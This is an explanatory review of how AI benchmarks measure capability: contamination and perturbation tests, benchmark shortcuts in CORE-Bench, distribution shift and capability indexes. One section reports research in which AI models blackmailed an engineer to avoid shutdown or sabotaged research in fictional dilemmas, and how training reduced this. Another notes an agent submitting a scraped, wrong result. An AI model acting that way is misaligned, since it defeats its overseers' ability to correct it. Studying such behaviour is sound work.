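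| Property | Considered alone | Allowing for the other properties |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 training rows | 9.3 | 8.0 |
| Grouped split | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Temporal split | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| A column with more than 50 categories | 4.2 | 1.9 |

Table size explains nearly all of the apparent weakness on temporal data, but not the weakness on grouped data, which was about the same when the researchers left out the large tables. The 95% interval for temporal splits is −2.8 to 3.1, so a loss of about three places is still possible. Only nine temporal datasets have 100,000 rows or fewer, so there is little evidence about the effect of time alone.

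Missing results made the foundation models look worse on large tables. TabPFN-2.6 and another foundation model, TabDPT, ran only on tables with up to 100,000 training rows. For the other 22 datasets, the researchers substituted the score of a random forest with default settings, which has an overall rating of just 875. Without these datasets, the foundation models caught up with the conventional methods on several subsets. The substituted scores explain only part of the gap, because TabICLv2 and the newer TabPFN-3 did run on the large tables and still fell far behind.

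The grouped results also depend on how researchers prepare the data. When each row of a group has its own label, BeyondArena removes the column that identifies the group so that models can't overfit to it. In a smaller test, keeping the column changed the order of the models a lot (the correlation was only 0.43). It helped TabPFN-2.6 substantially, and the researchers accept that removing the column put that model at a disadvantage. Some of the apparent weakness of foundation models on grouped data may therefore come from how the data was prepared.

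Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, and some of them helped to create TabPFN-2.6 and TabPFN-3. Others contributed to TabICLv2 or RealMLP. Bias towards Prior Labs can't easily explain why RealMLP beat the company's model. But some of the researchers' choices, such as trying only 25 settings for each conventional method, may have favoured the foundation models, so the true gap on large tables could be wider.

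### What changed within months

In September, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) introduced a model aimed at these weaknesses. The model ranked first overall on BeyondArena and improved on TabPFN-3 in every subset. Tuned neural networks still led on grouped, temporal and large data, though by much less than before. On grouped and temporal tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best conventional methods.

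The developers had changed the synthetic training tasks to include tables whose test rows come from a different group than the labelled rows. Bouadi and colleagues' generator, described earlier, uses a similar idea in its "shift" stage. The new tasks probably helped, but TabPFN-3.5 also has a wider network and a new way of encoding values, so we can't tell from the result how much of the gain came from the tasks.

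The claim about grouped data needs some caution. Prior Labs gave its models the column that identifies the group, which the official procedure removes. The test groups in a grouped split are new, so this column can't reveal their labels directly, but it does show which rows belong together. Using it is legitimate if it will also be available when the model is deployed, but a fair comparison would let every method choose whether to use it. There are also only about 14 grouped and nine temporal datasets in this size range. And the developers knew where earlier versions had failed on BeyondArena, much as entrants to AlgoPerf knew its base workloads. A new collection of grouped datasets would better test whether the improvement is general.

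The overall leaderboard changed quickly. In an October snapshot in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), RealMLP had dropped from first place to twelfth, behind eleven foundation models that ran without tuning. TabPFN-2.6's rating had fallen from 1,224 in June to 1,176, although the model was the same. Elo ratings, like AlgoPerf's scores, depend on which other models are in the comparison, and stronger ones had joined. Cheng and colleagues report that their own model came tenth of 41 across all 142 datasets.

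Other developers highlight only their results on the part of the benchmark with random splits. Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026), published in November, emphasizes Seldon's second place among 42 entries on that track, with a rating of 1,518 compared with 1,576 for the leader, Kumo-Tabular. The report mentions only in passing that Seldon came fourth on all 142 datasets. Neuralk-AI explains that its models don't represent temporal or grouped structure.

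That explains why the models might do worse on such data, but it doesn't justify leaving the data out of the headline, since the leaderboard can score a model on later rows even if the model doesn't represent time. Bob, or a hospital with new patients, needs the results on the 39 omitted datasets to know what to expect. Fourth place is still a strong result, but an average in which 73% of the datasets have random splits doesn't show how Seldon ranks on the other 27%. Neuralk-AI could have shown this by reporting the temporal and grouped tracks separately.

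### Methods designed for unseen domains

Some training methods are designed to help models handle data from new sources, a goal known as domain generalization. Researchers train a model on several domains, such as different kitchens, and test it on one they have held out. This is a grouped split with the domain as the group. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight such methods for data that combine several types of input, such as video and sound. They compared these methods with ordinary training, which pools all the training domains and minimises the average error.

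Earlier papers had used different datasets, input types and training procedures. Dong and colleagues gave every method the same splits and optimizers. They tried each method with its default settings and ten random alternatives, and chose among these settings using only data from the training domains. They trained 7,402 networks. The table gives average accuracy on the held-out domains for ordinary training and three of the eight methods. The "oracle" is a network trained directly on the target domain.

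| Method | Actions in kitchens | Actions by humans, animals and cartoons | Motor faults | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.8% | 68.9% | 69.9% | 65.6% |
| MOOSA | 63.8% | 71.0% | 78.2% | 66.6% |
| MBCD | 64.9% | 70.2% | 69.1% | 62.3% |
| GMP | 62.6% | 68.7% | 77.5% | 62.4% |
| Oracle | 71.1% | 92.8% | 99.9% | 75.2% |

(For the two action datasets, these figures are for video with sound.)

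Dong and colleagues conclude that the specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ordinary training. This fits the sentiment results, where the best method gained one percentage point and several did worse, but it understates the results on motor faults, where MOOSA gained more than eight points. When several domains were available for training, MOOSA also had a higher average accuracy than ordinary training in all ten combinations of dataset and input types. The other methods were less consistent. MBCD was the best method on kitchen actions with video and sound but the worst on motor faults, so testing only on kitchen actions would have made it look more broadly useful than it is.

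Pretraining can also undo a split by exposing a model to the kind of data that the split holds out. On the dataset of humans, animals and cartoons, the largest version of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text from the web, reached 91.1% with no training on the benchmark. That is 20 points above the best specialised method and close to the oracle. On the kitchen videos, the same model reached only 33.0%, compared with 59.8% for ordinary training. CLIP's pretraining data very likely included many cartoons, even though the benchmark's training data held them out. Someone who only needs to recognise actions in cartoons can still use CLIP, but its score is poor evidence of how well it would handle a style of image it has never seen.

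## Language models and agents on fresh, altered and unfamiliar tasks

Pretraining can undermine a test of a large language model even more than it did CLIP's test on cartoons, because the training text may include the test questions and answers. Outsiders can seldom check whether it does, so researchers change the test and see whether the score drops.

In one school problem, Ana buys three boxes of 12 eggs, uses seven, and wants to know how many are left. Researchers can test a model on a fresh problem of the same kind and difficulty, perhaps about train tickets. The task distribution P stays the same and only the sample is new, so a lower score suggests that the model had memorised some of the old problems. Researchers can also alter the details of the old problem, so that Tom buys five boxes of ten. A model that works out the answer should do as well as before, while one that relies on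 the familiar wording may fail. A third option is to test the model on a different field or family of tasks, such as reading a map. This changes P and shows how broad the model's ability is.

Scores may also drop simply because the fresh problems are harder than the old ones, an alteration has made a question ambiguous, or the new field is harder for everyone.

### School arithmetic in 2024

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested models on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems. People wrote all the problems without help from language models, aiming for the same number of solution steps as in GSM8K. The researchers then discarded some problems so that the answers in the two sets were similar in magnitude.

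Tests on people were also used to check that the old and new problems were equally hard. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.

Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the fresh problems. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than four points between sets of this size. The Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy at almost every model size. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to lose more, which suggests memorisation. The leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Even Phi-2, which dropped six points, solved more than half of the fresh problems, so memorisation had inflated its score but didn't account for most of it.

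In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled in each one 50 times with different names and numbers, which gave 50 versions of a 100-question test. Changing the numbers hurt accuracy more than changing the names. Of 25 models, 21 did better on the original questions than on a typical altered version, though the difference was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest. In another experiment, the researchers added a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. They suggest that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and can't truly reason.

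These results are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they appear. Mirzadeh and colleagues emphasise that Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores on the 50 versions differed by more than 12 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. But a model with an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly would typically have scores spanning about 18 points across 50 tests of 100 questions. The spread mostly shows that the models make mistakes and that each test is short.

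The extra clauses are also ambiguous, because people usually mention a detail for a reason. If the egg problem adds that five of the eggs are cracked, subtracting them may be a sensible reading of the question. Some of the drop may therefore come from disagreement about what the question means.

### Newer models on altered questions

More recent models cope with most of these changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 problems in several ways. Distracting context caused only one model, GPT-4o mini, to collapse, and the stronger models handled most changes in format and wording.

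On harder problems, the results differ more between models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to problems from the AIME exam. Average accuracy fell by 53% for Nemotron-7B and 47% for Qwen3-30B, two models with downloadable weights. Most closed models did well, but Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, mainly because it refused to answer many of the transformed questions. Those refusals are failures for the user, but they are little evidence of whether the model could have solved the problems.

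Typing errors can still lower a language model's accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 in its thinking mode lost an average of 14.7 percentage points when the questions contained keyboard errors. This was the largest loss among the frontier models tested, even though the thinking mode was about as accurate as the standard mode on clean text. Accuracy fell most on arithmetic problems. The sample size was only 100, so small differences between models are weak evidence, but a loss this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

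Altering a task can also change what counts as a good answer. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) gave scientific agents flawed evidence or false premises. Tampering with data and statistics lowered the eight models' accuracy by 34 to 53 percentage points, but their measured progress through the work fell by less than four points. The agents mostly carried on as if nothing were wrong. GPT-5.6 was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5 on the original tasks (96.4% against 94.8%), but its accuracy fell more when a premise was invalid. Ignoring a changed name and noticing a false premise are different skills, so success at one is poor evidence of success at the other.

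### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) combines fresh questions with altered ones. The benchmark has 544 short questions in 136 families, each made up of a newly written question and three variants that use the same logic with different names, wording or layout. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The researchers put every question to each of 18 models six times, without search or other tools.

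They report ordinary accuracy, which is the share of all answers that are correct, and a much stricter score for each family. The strict score is the probability that four attempts at each of the four questions, drawn from the six recorded attempts, are all correct. If c(j) of the six attempts at question j were correct, then

family score = the product over the four questions of C(c(j), 4) / C(6, 4),

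where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts out of c. Suppose a model always gets three of the questions right and makes one mistake in six attempts at the fourth. Its ordinary accuracy is 23/24, or 96%, but its family score is 5/15, or 33%. A second mistake on the same question lowers the family score to 7%, and a third lowers it to zero.

The top five models had an ordinary accuracy of 96% to 98%. Their family scores, which count a family as solved only if 16 answers in a row are correct, ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 percentage points on ordinary accuracy and 29.4 points on the family score. Much of this widening occurs because differences in accuracy compound over 16 answers. Ordinary accuracy may matter more to someone who checks every answer, while the family score is more relevant to an automated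 process that runs unsupervised.

Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the four-question families with any failure had just one troublesome question, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. This is surprising because a model that lacked a skill, such as counting, should fail several questions in the same family. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the average family score was 80.5%, only slightly above the 77.4% expected if failures on the four questions were independent.

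However, different models often failed on the same question, so the failures weren't simply random. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant. The models failed it in 78 of 108 attempts, and failed the other three questions 11 times in total. The researchers had checked this family for ambiguity and consistent logic. Small changes to a question can therefore still make a large difference to how well current models do, even when people can't see why.

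These failure rates don't apply to everyday questions, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had failed it at least once. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the questions were complete, but they probably share some weaknesses with those earlier models.

The questions are also harder than the benchmark's name suggests. Four people tried the original question in each family, and the researchers kept only families where at least three of them got it right. Even after this selection, 90.8% of the people's answers were correct, which is lower than the top models' accuracy on a single try. People did not answer the variants or repeat the test, so we don't know what family score a person would get.

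The ranking also depends on the mix of questions. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of wrong answers, and more than half of the families include images. Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher overall family score than Gemini 4 Hydrogen (73.7% to 68.9%), but Hydrogen scores higher on mathematical and algorithmic questions (93.3% to 83.3%) and lower on vision (47.9% to 62.4%). There are only 40 mathematical families, so chance could explain some of Hydrogen's lead, but someone with no images to process has little reason to prefer Fable.

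### CORE-Bench before and after its repair

An agent consists of a language model and a program, often called a scaffold, that gives the model tools, carries out its commands and determines when to stop. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The agent receives a paper's code and data and must get the code running and answer questions about the results. In the hardest version, it gets no installation instructions beyond the README file.

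By 2026, the best agents had almost reached the maximum score on the 45 tasks in this version. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) went through the agents' logs to find out what the scores meant. They found shortcuts in 20 tasks and errors in 15. Four tasks had both, so 31 of the 45 had at least one of these problems.

In one task, an agent had to give the label of the blue line in a graph. It could guess the answer without running anything, because a common plotting program assigns colours in a fixed order. In another, it could get the required number by counting rows in a file that came with the paper. The errors included a question about the highest value on an axis for which the official answer was the lowest, and some tasks that needed data or software that was no longer available.

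Shortcuts raise scores and errors lower them, so the average score alone doesn't reveal either. Weaker agents hadn't exposed most of these problems because they got stuck earlier, often on incompatible software versions. So the tasks an agent actually faces can depend on its ability. For example, the graph question tests whether a weak agent can install software, but it may test whether a strong one can guess colours.

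Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, corrected 15 and added 10 new ones to produce the 39-task CORE-Bench v1.1. Scores remained high after these changes. Of 20 combinations of model, settings and agent program, the best solved all 39 tasks and several others solved 38.

### The same model with different agent programs

Some of the 20 combinations used the same model at the same setting with different agent programs. In the table, "developer's program" means Codex CLI for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Claude Code for Anthropic's Opus models. A dash marks a combination that Nadgir and colleagues didn't test.

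| Model and reasoning setting | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium | 51.3% | – | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.4, high | – | 84.6% | 97.4% |
| Opus 4.5, thinking on | – | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Opus 4.6, thinking off | 100% | 82.1% | – |

GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning solved 37 tasks with Codex CLI and 20 with CORE-Agent. The 95% intervals for the solve rates, 83% to 99% and 36% to 66%, don't overlap, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The time limit can't explain it either, because CORE-Agent had five hours per task and Codex CLI had 45 minutes.

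Opus 4.6 got its perfect score with CORE-Agent, so CORE-Agent isn't simply a bad program. A longer time limit may have helped. OpenCode and Claude Code had only 45 minutes, and timeouts caused nine of OpenCode's 20 failures and five of Claude Code's seven. Equal time limits might well reduce Opus 4.6's advantage with CORE-Agent.

In the logs, GPT-5.4 got its answer by looking at an image of a graph in 56% of runs with CORE-Agent, compared with 1% with Codex CLI. Agents using CORE-Agent also more often abandoned the paper's code and rewrote it from scratch. Across all the agent programs, agents got the right answer 95% of the time when they repaired the original code and 68% of the time when they rewrote it. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both strategies, which suggests that it doesn't arise just because agents rewrite code on harder tasks.

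In one task, GPT-5.4 had to reproduce a result from a paper's machine-learning program. With CORE-Agent, it found that the links to the data were broken, searched the web for the paper's published results, and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. With Codex CLI, the program crashed, but the model found the cause, changed one setting and ran it successfully.

Even the version of the agent program can change measured accuracy. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher with Codex CLI version 0.122 than with version 0.130, where it issued fewer commands and wrote a quarter as much output. A claim that GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.1 "can reproduce scientific papers" is therefore incomplete without the tasks, the settings, the agent program and its version, and the time limit.

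### CORE-Bench in other fields

The repaired benchmark covers computer science, medicine and the social sciences. To find out whether the high scores carried over, Nadgir and colleagues built another set of 19 tasks: ten from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. They tested 12 agents on it, all using Codex CLI. Six are shown here.

| Model and reasoning setting | Repaired benchmark, 39 tasks | Mostly other fields, 19 tasks | 95% interval for the 19 tasks |
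|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium | 84.6% | 89.5% | 69% to 97% |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 94.9% | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium | 97.4% | 89.5% | 69% to 97% |
| GPT-5.4, low | 92.3% | 84.2% | 62% to 95% |
| GPT-5.4, high | 97.4% | 89.5% | 69% to 97% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 97.4% | 100% | 83% to 100% |

The 12 agents averaged 94.0% on the repaired benchmark and 90.8% on the new tasks, and every agent solved at least 16 of the 19 new tasks. A much larger drop would be expected if the agents had learned only the quirks of the original benchmark.

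The results rule out a large general failure, but the intervals are too wide to show whether the agents do slightly worse in engineering than in medicine, or which agent is best. Each task counts for more than five percentage points, so the difference between 89.5% and 100% is two tasks. An agent that solved 17 of 19 could have a true success rate below 70% on tasks of this kind.

Nadgir and colleagues support their conclusion by noting that the top five agents' scores on the new tasks are statistically indistinguishable. The high scores themselves are better evidence. The comparison adds very little, because the test uses the square root of the number of tasks as the sample size, so 19 tasks count as about four. By the same formula, an agent that solved only 11 tasks would be indistinguishable from one that solved all 19.

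The researchers' cleanup of the new tasks may also have raised the scores a little. In a final round, they looked at tasks that the Codex CLI agents had failed and removed five after finding errors. Removing faulty tasks is reasonable, but checking only failures misses faulty tasks that agents happened to pass. Reviewing every task before the final runs would have avoided this.

The new tasks came from a different field but involved the same kind of work, with code and data supplied and a definite answer to find. The comparison doesn't show that the scores would carry over with CORE-Agent, because the researchers didn't include it.

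In a small randomised trial that came closer to real use, five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 machine learning and social science papers that hadn't been selected for reproducibility. They worked alone on half the attempts and with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI on the other half. The attempts without the agent took about 2.1 times as long. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 attempts without the agent hit the three-hour limit and none of the 25 with it did. In 19 of the assisted attempts, the agent needed no help after setup. The participants co-authored the study and knew when they had an agent, which could have influenced the times. The results were also not independently verified.

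### Small models on grid puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. In each puzzle, a few pairs of grids illustrate an unstated rule, which the solver must apply to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to be unlike anything the solver has practised, so they are well suited to testing breadth.

Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, trained three small models on families of ARC-style puzzles. A program generates the puzzles in each family, keeping the rule the same and varying details such as colours, positions and grid sizes. The best model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 54.4% of new puzzles from the families it had trained on, but at most 3.5% of the original ARC evaluation puzzles. The other two models solved 32.8% and 21.1% of the new puzzles, but at most 2.75% and 2.0%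 of the ARC puzzles. The ARC figures are the best that each model reached at any point in training, so the true drop may be larger.

Nishat and colleagues caution that the ARC puzzles differ from the training puzzles in both novelty and difficulty. A model might score 3.5% because it can't use unfamiliar rules, or because the rules would be too hard for it even with practice. Separating these explanations would require a test on unfamiliar puzzle families that are as easy as the familiar ones. The researchers' puzzle generator can produce such families, but the study didn't include that test.

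Another of their experiments does allow this separation, but for grid size rather than rules. They trained models on either small or large grids from the same families and tested each model on both sizes.

| Model | Trained and tested on small grids | Trained on small, tested on large | Trained and tested on large grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5% | 24.3% | 65.0% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 53.1% | 12.7% | 42.4% |
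| T5Gemma | 64.4% | 5.9% | 33.9% |

Qwen3's accuracy fell by 44.2 percentage points from small to large grids. With practice on large grids, the same model reached 65.0%, so their extra difficulty explains only about 3.5 points of the drop. The other 40.7 points come from lack of practice with that size. For T5Gemma, difficulty explains about half of the drop, 30.5 of 58.5 points. The total drops alone would make the two models' failures look much more alike than they are.

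The form of the answer can also change the ranking. When the models had to produce the new grid directly, Qwen3 scored 44.3% and Qwen1.5-MoE scored 33.7%. When they had to write a short program that produced it, Qwen1.5-MoE scored higher, at 59.0% to Qwen3's 52.3%.

The ARC study suggests that a model can score high on practised families of puzzles and still have almost no success elsewhere. It doesn't show how frontier models would do, because it used one small model of each type, fine-tuned on a narrow set of puzzles, and frontier models are far larger and much more broadly trained. The CORE-Bench agents, for example, performed only slightly worse when the field changed, though the rules of the work stayed the same.

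### Training on cases like the test

Developers can cause the same problem by training a model on cases that resemble a particular test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, looking at behaviour rather than skill. Earlier research by Anthropic, which develops Claude, had found that AI models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to reduce this behaviour in general, and measured it with three kinds of scenario, involving blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime.

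The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that resembled the test. In each example, an AI had an opportunity to do something unethical and didn't take it. This training reduced the rate of harmful actions on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

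Training on cases like the test improved the score on that task distribution but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. It also made the original test less useful for detecting the problem.

Another dataset was much less like the test. In its examples, a person faces an ethical dilemma and asks the AI for advice, whereas in the test the AI faces the dilemma itself and has to act. A model trained on 3 million tokens of it did as well on the test as one trained on about 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test. The model trained on the smaller dataset also had the best overall result for misaligned behaviour on the separate audits.

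Other broad training helped too. The researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations also made the model improve faster on the test, even though it never needed the tools.

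All of these results come from one company's audits of its own models, mostly in experiments on small and mid-sized ones. The audits cover more situations than the original test but are still a finite sample, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

The advice data differed from the test, but that alone didn't make it effective. In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the model trained on the advice data still took harmful actions 19% of the time, only slightly less than the 22% before training.

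## How far scores on different tasks rise and fall together

Language models that do well on mathematics tests usually also do well on coding and reasoning tests. This correlation is the best reason to doubt that every claim about capability must specify a task distribution. If scores on all kinds of tasks rise and fall together, scores on a few tests can predict scores on many others, and changing the weights in P will seldom change which of two models scores higher.

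Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used rank correlations to measure how similarly 15 benchmarks order models. A correlation of 1 means that the models rank in the same order on both benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

### Fitting a common factor

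To turn this agreement into predictions, researchers assume that each model has a single ability C and each benchmark a single difficulty D. Item response theory, a method for comparing students who sat different exams, supplies the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α controls how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. With α = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%.

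Suppose three models have the following scores on two benchmarks, both with α = 1:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| K | 50% | not tested |
| L | 73% | 27% |
| M | not tested | 50% |

L is one unit above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one, so their difficulties are two units apart. K is level with the easy benchmark and M with the hard one, so M's ability is two units higher than K's, although K and M have no benchmark in common. The formula also predicts the scores missing from the table, which are 88% for M on the easy benchmark and 12% for K on the hard one. Real scores never fit this exactly, so a program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that make the errors as small as possible.

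If the formula were exactly right, the model with the higher C would have the higher expected score on every benchmark, and so under every P. Methods A and B from the first section, whose ranking reverses when the share of family X changes, couldn't both exist. We could say which model is better without knowing P, but we would still need P to predict how well a model will do, because that also depends on D.

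### What the Epoch Capabilities Index predicts

The best-known number of this kind for language models is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks. Its scale is defined so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026.

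The same gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) raises scores more on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of about 145. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted an early version of the index to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They then checked how well the fitted numbers reproduced those scores using R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for. R² averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Because the same scores were used in the fit, these figures measure how well one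 number summarises known results, which is easier than predicting new ones.

A harder test used time horizons from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human professional takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues related C to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models and checked the result on the rest, where R² was 0.85. Only 18 of the individual benchmarks had enough data for the same test, and their median R² was 0.62. One of them, FrontierMath, reached 0.97, but on only about ten models.

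The combined number predicts horizons better than a typical single benchmark does. But this test is easier to pass than it looks. The models came out over several years in which horizons grew rapidly, so any number that rises steadily with release date would have predicted horizons fairly well.

### One line before and after a shift

Scores can also rise and fall together when the task stays the same and the data change. When Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the accuracies of many networks on the old and new sets lay close to a single line. This is surprising because the total variation bound allows a model's accuracy to change by almost any amount if the old and new data differ enough. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that the pattern is much more widespread. They tested more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour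 methods to vision transformers. After applying the probit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, they plotted accuracy before each shift against accuracy after it.

| Change in the data | R² of the line | Models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a recreated test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet to a recreated test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images to later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
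| Wildlife photos to new cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photos to new cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10, training for longer, using more data or changing the hyperparameters moved a model's ordinary and shifted test scores together along the same line. For shifts like this one, the ordinary test score predicts very well which model will do best on the shifted data.

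A model's accuracy on the original test distribution is a worse guide to its accuracy on a shifted distribution than to its rank among other models there, because accuracy usually falls under the shift. Suppose a shift lowers every model's accuracy by 0.5 on the probit scale. A model with 95% accuracy falls to 87%, and one with 80% falls to 63%. Accuracies before and after the shift are perfectly correlated on that scale, but the second model's error rate has risen from 20% to 37%.

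Sometimes the scores don't fall on a line. Miller and colleagues took models that detect tumours in tissue samples and tested them on samples from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. The hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, so two models may do equally well at the original hospitals even though only one depends on colours that change at the new one. Strong data augmentation, which varies the training images artificially, reduced the spread but didn't remove it.

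Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several datasets where models that did better before the data shifted did worse afterwards. Choosing a model by its ordinary test score would have missed the ones that did best after the shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify one cause and analyse it mathematically for linear classifiers. If some training labels are wrong, a model can fit them only by using irrelevant features, which may hurt accuracy much more on the new data.

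In *ODP-Bench* (2025), algorithms designed to predict accuracy after a shift also failed on datasets where a strong but spurious correlation defined the subgroups. On subgroups without such a correlation, the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance averaged between 0.64 and 0.79. It therefore helps to check, before relying on the line, whether a model could have scored well by using a feature that the shift will change.

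### Which models are in the comparison

The correlation between scores on two benchmarks depends on which models are included as well as on the benchmarks. Suppose a model's score in each domain is the sum of a shared ability and a separate part for that domain, and the separate parts have a standard deviation of 1. Among models from many different years, the shared ability might have a standard deviation of 3, which gives a correlation between domains of 9/(9 + 1) = 0.90. Among models from the same few months, the shared ability might have a standard deviation of only 0.5, which gives a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.20 for the same two domains.

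Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations. METR's results, for example, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will come in a similar order on almost any benchmark. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. With five models, a measured correlation of 0.73, the median over all pairs, is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.98.

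People choosing a model usually compare the latest ones, and the common factor is least useful for that comparison. In October 2026, five leading models had ECI scores between 166 and 169 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). With gaps this small, strengths in particular domains can easily decide the order. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 beat Gemini 4 Hydrogen overall on Kelly and colleagues' benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, but scored lower on its mathematical questions.

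Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, than their general ability predicted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the advantage in software persisted across most generations of Claude, while the weakness in mathematics may be shrinking. For Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the index calculated from mathematics benchmarks alone was within a point of the general index.

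Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such patterns in all the benchmarks at once using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation. The first component gave positive weight to every benchmark listed and accounted for about half the variation. The second, which was only borderline significant, gave positive weight to tests of agents and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The analysis filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which probably made the results look more alike than they are.

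### One ability or many investments

The same article gives two explanations for the large first component. A single ability may underlie all the scores, so that a developer who improves it raises them all. Goldblum and colleagues measured a bias towards simple solutions, which could contribute to such an ability. Alternatively, many unrelated abilities may rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for work on each.

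Scores on different benchmarks could rise together because models have a single general ability or because developers invest separately in many kinds of tasks. Benchmark scores look much the same under both explanations, but the explanations predict different results on tasks that nobody has tested. A single ability should carry over to those tasks. If the correlation comes from separate investments, scores on a task that no developer has worked on may not follow the others at all. The article treats Claude's uneven profile as weak evidence for separate investments, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't also produce exceptional mathematics. It suggests testing models on something unusual that wasn't in their training data, but outsiders don't know what that data contained.

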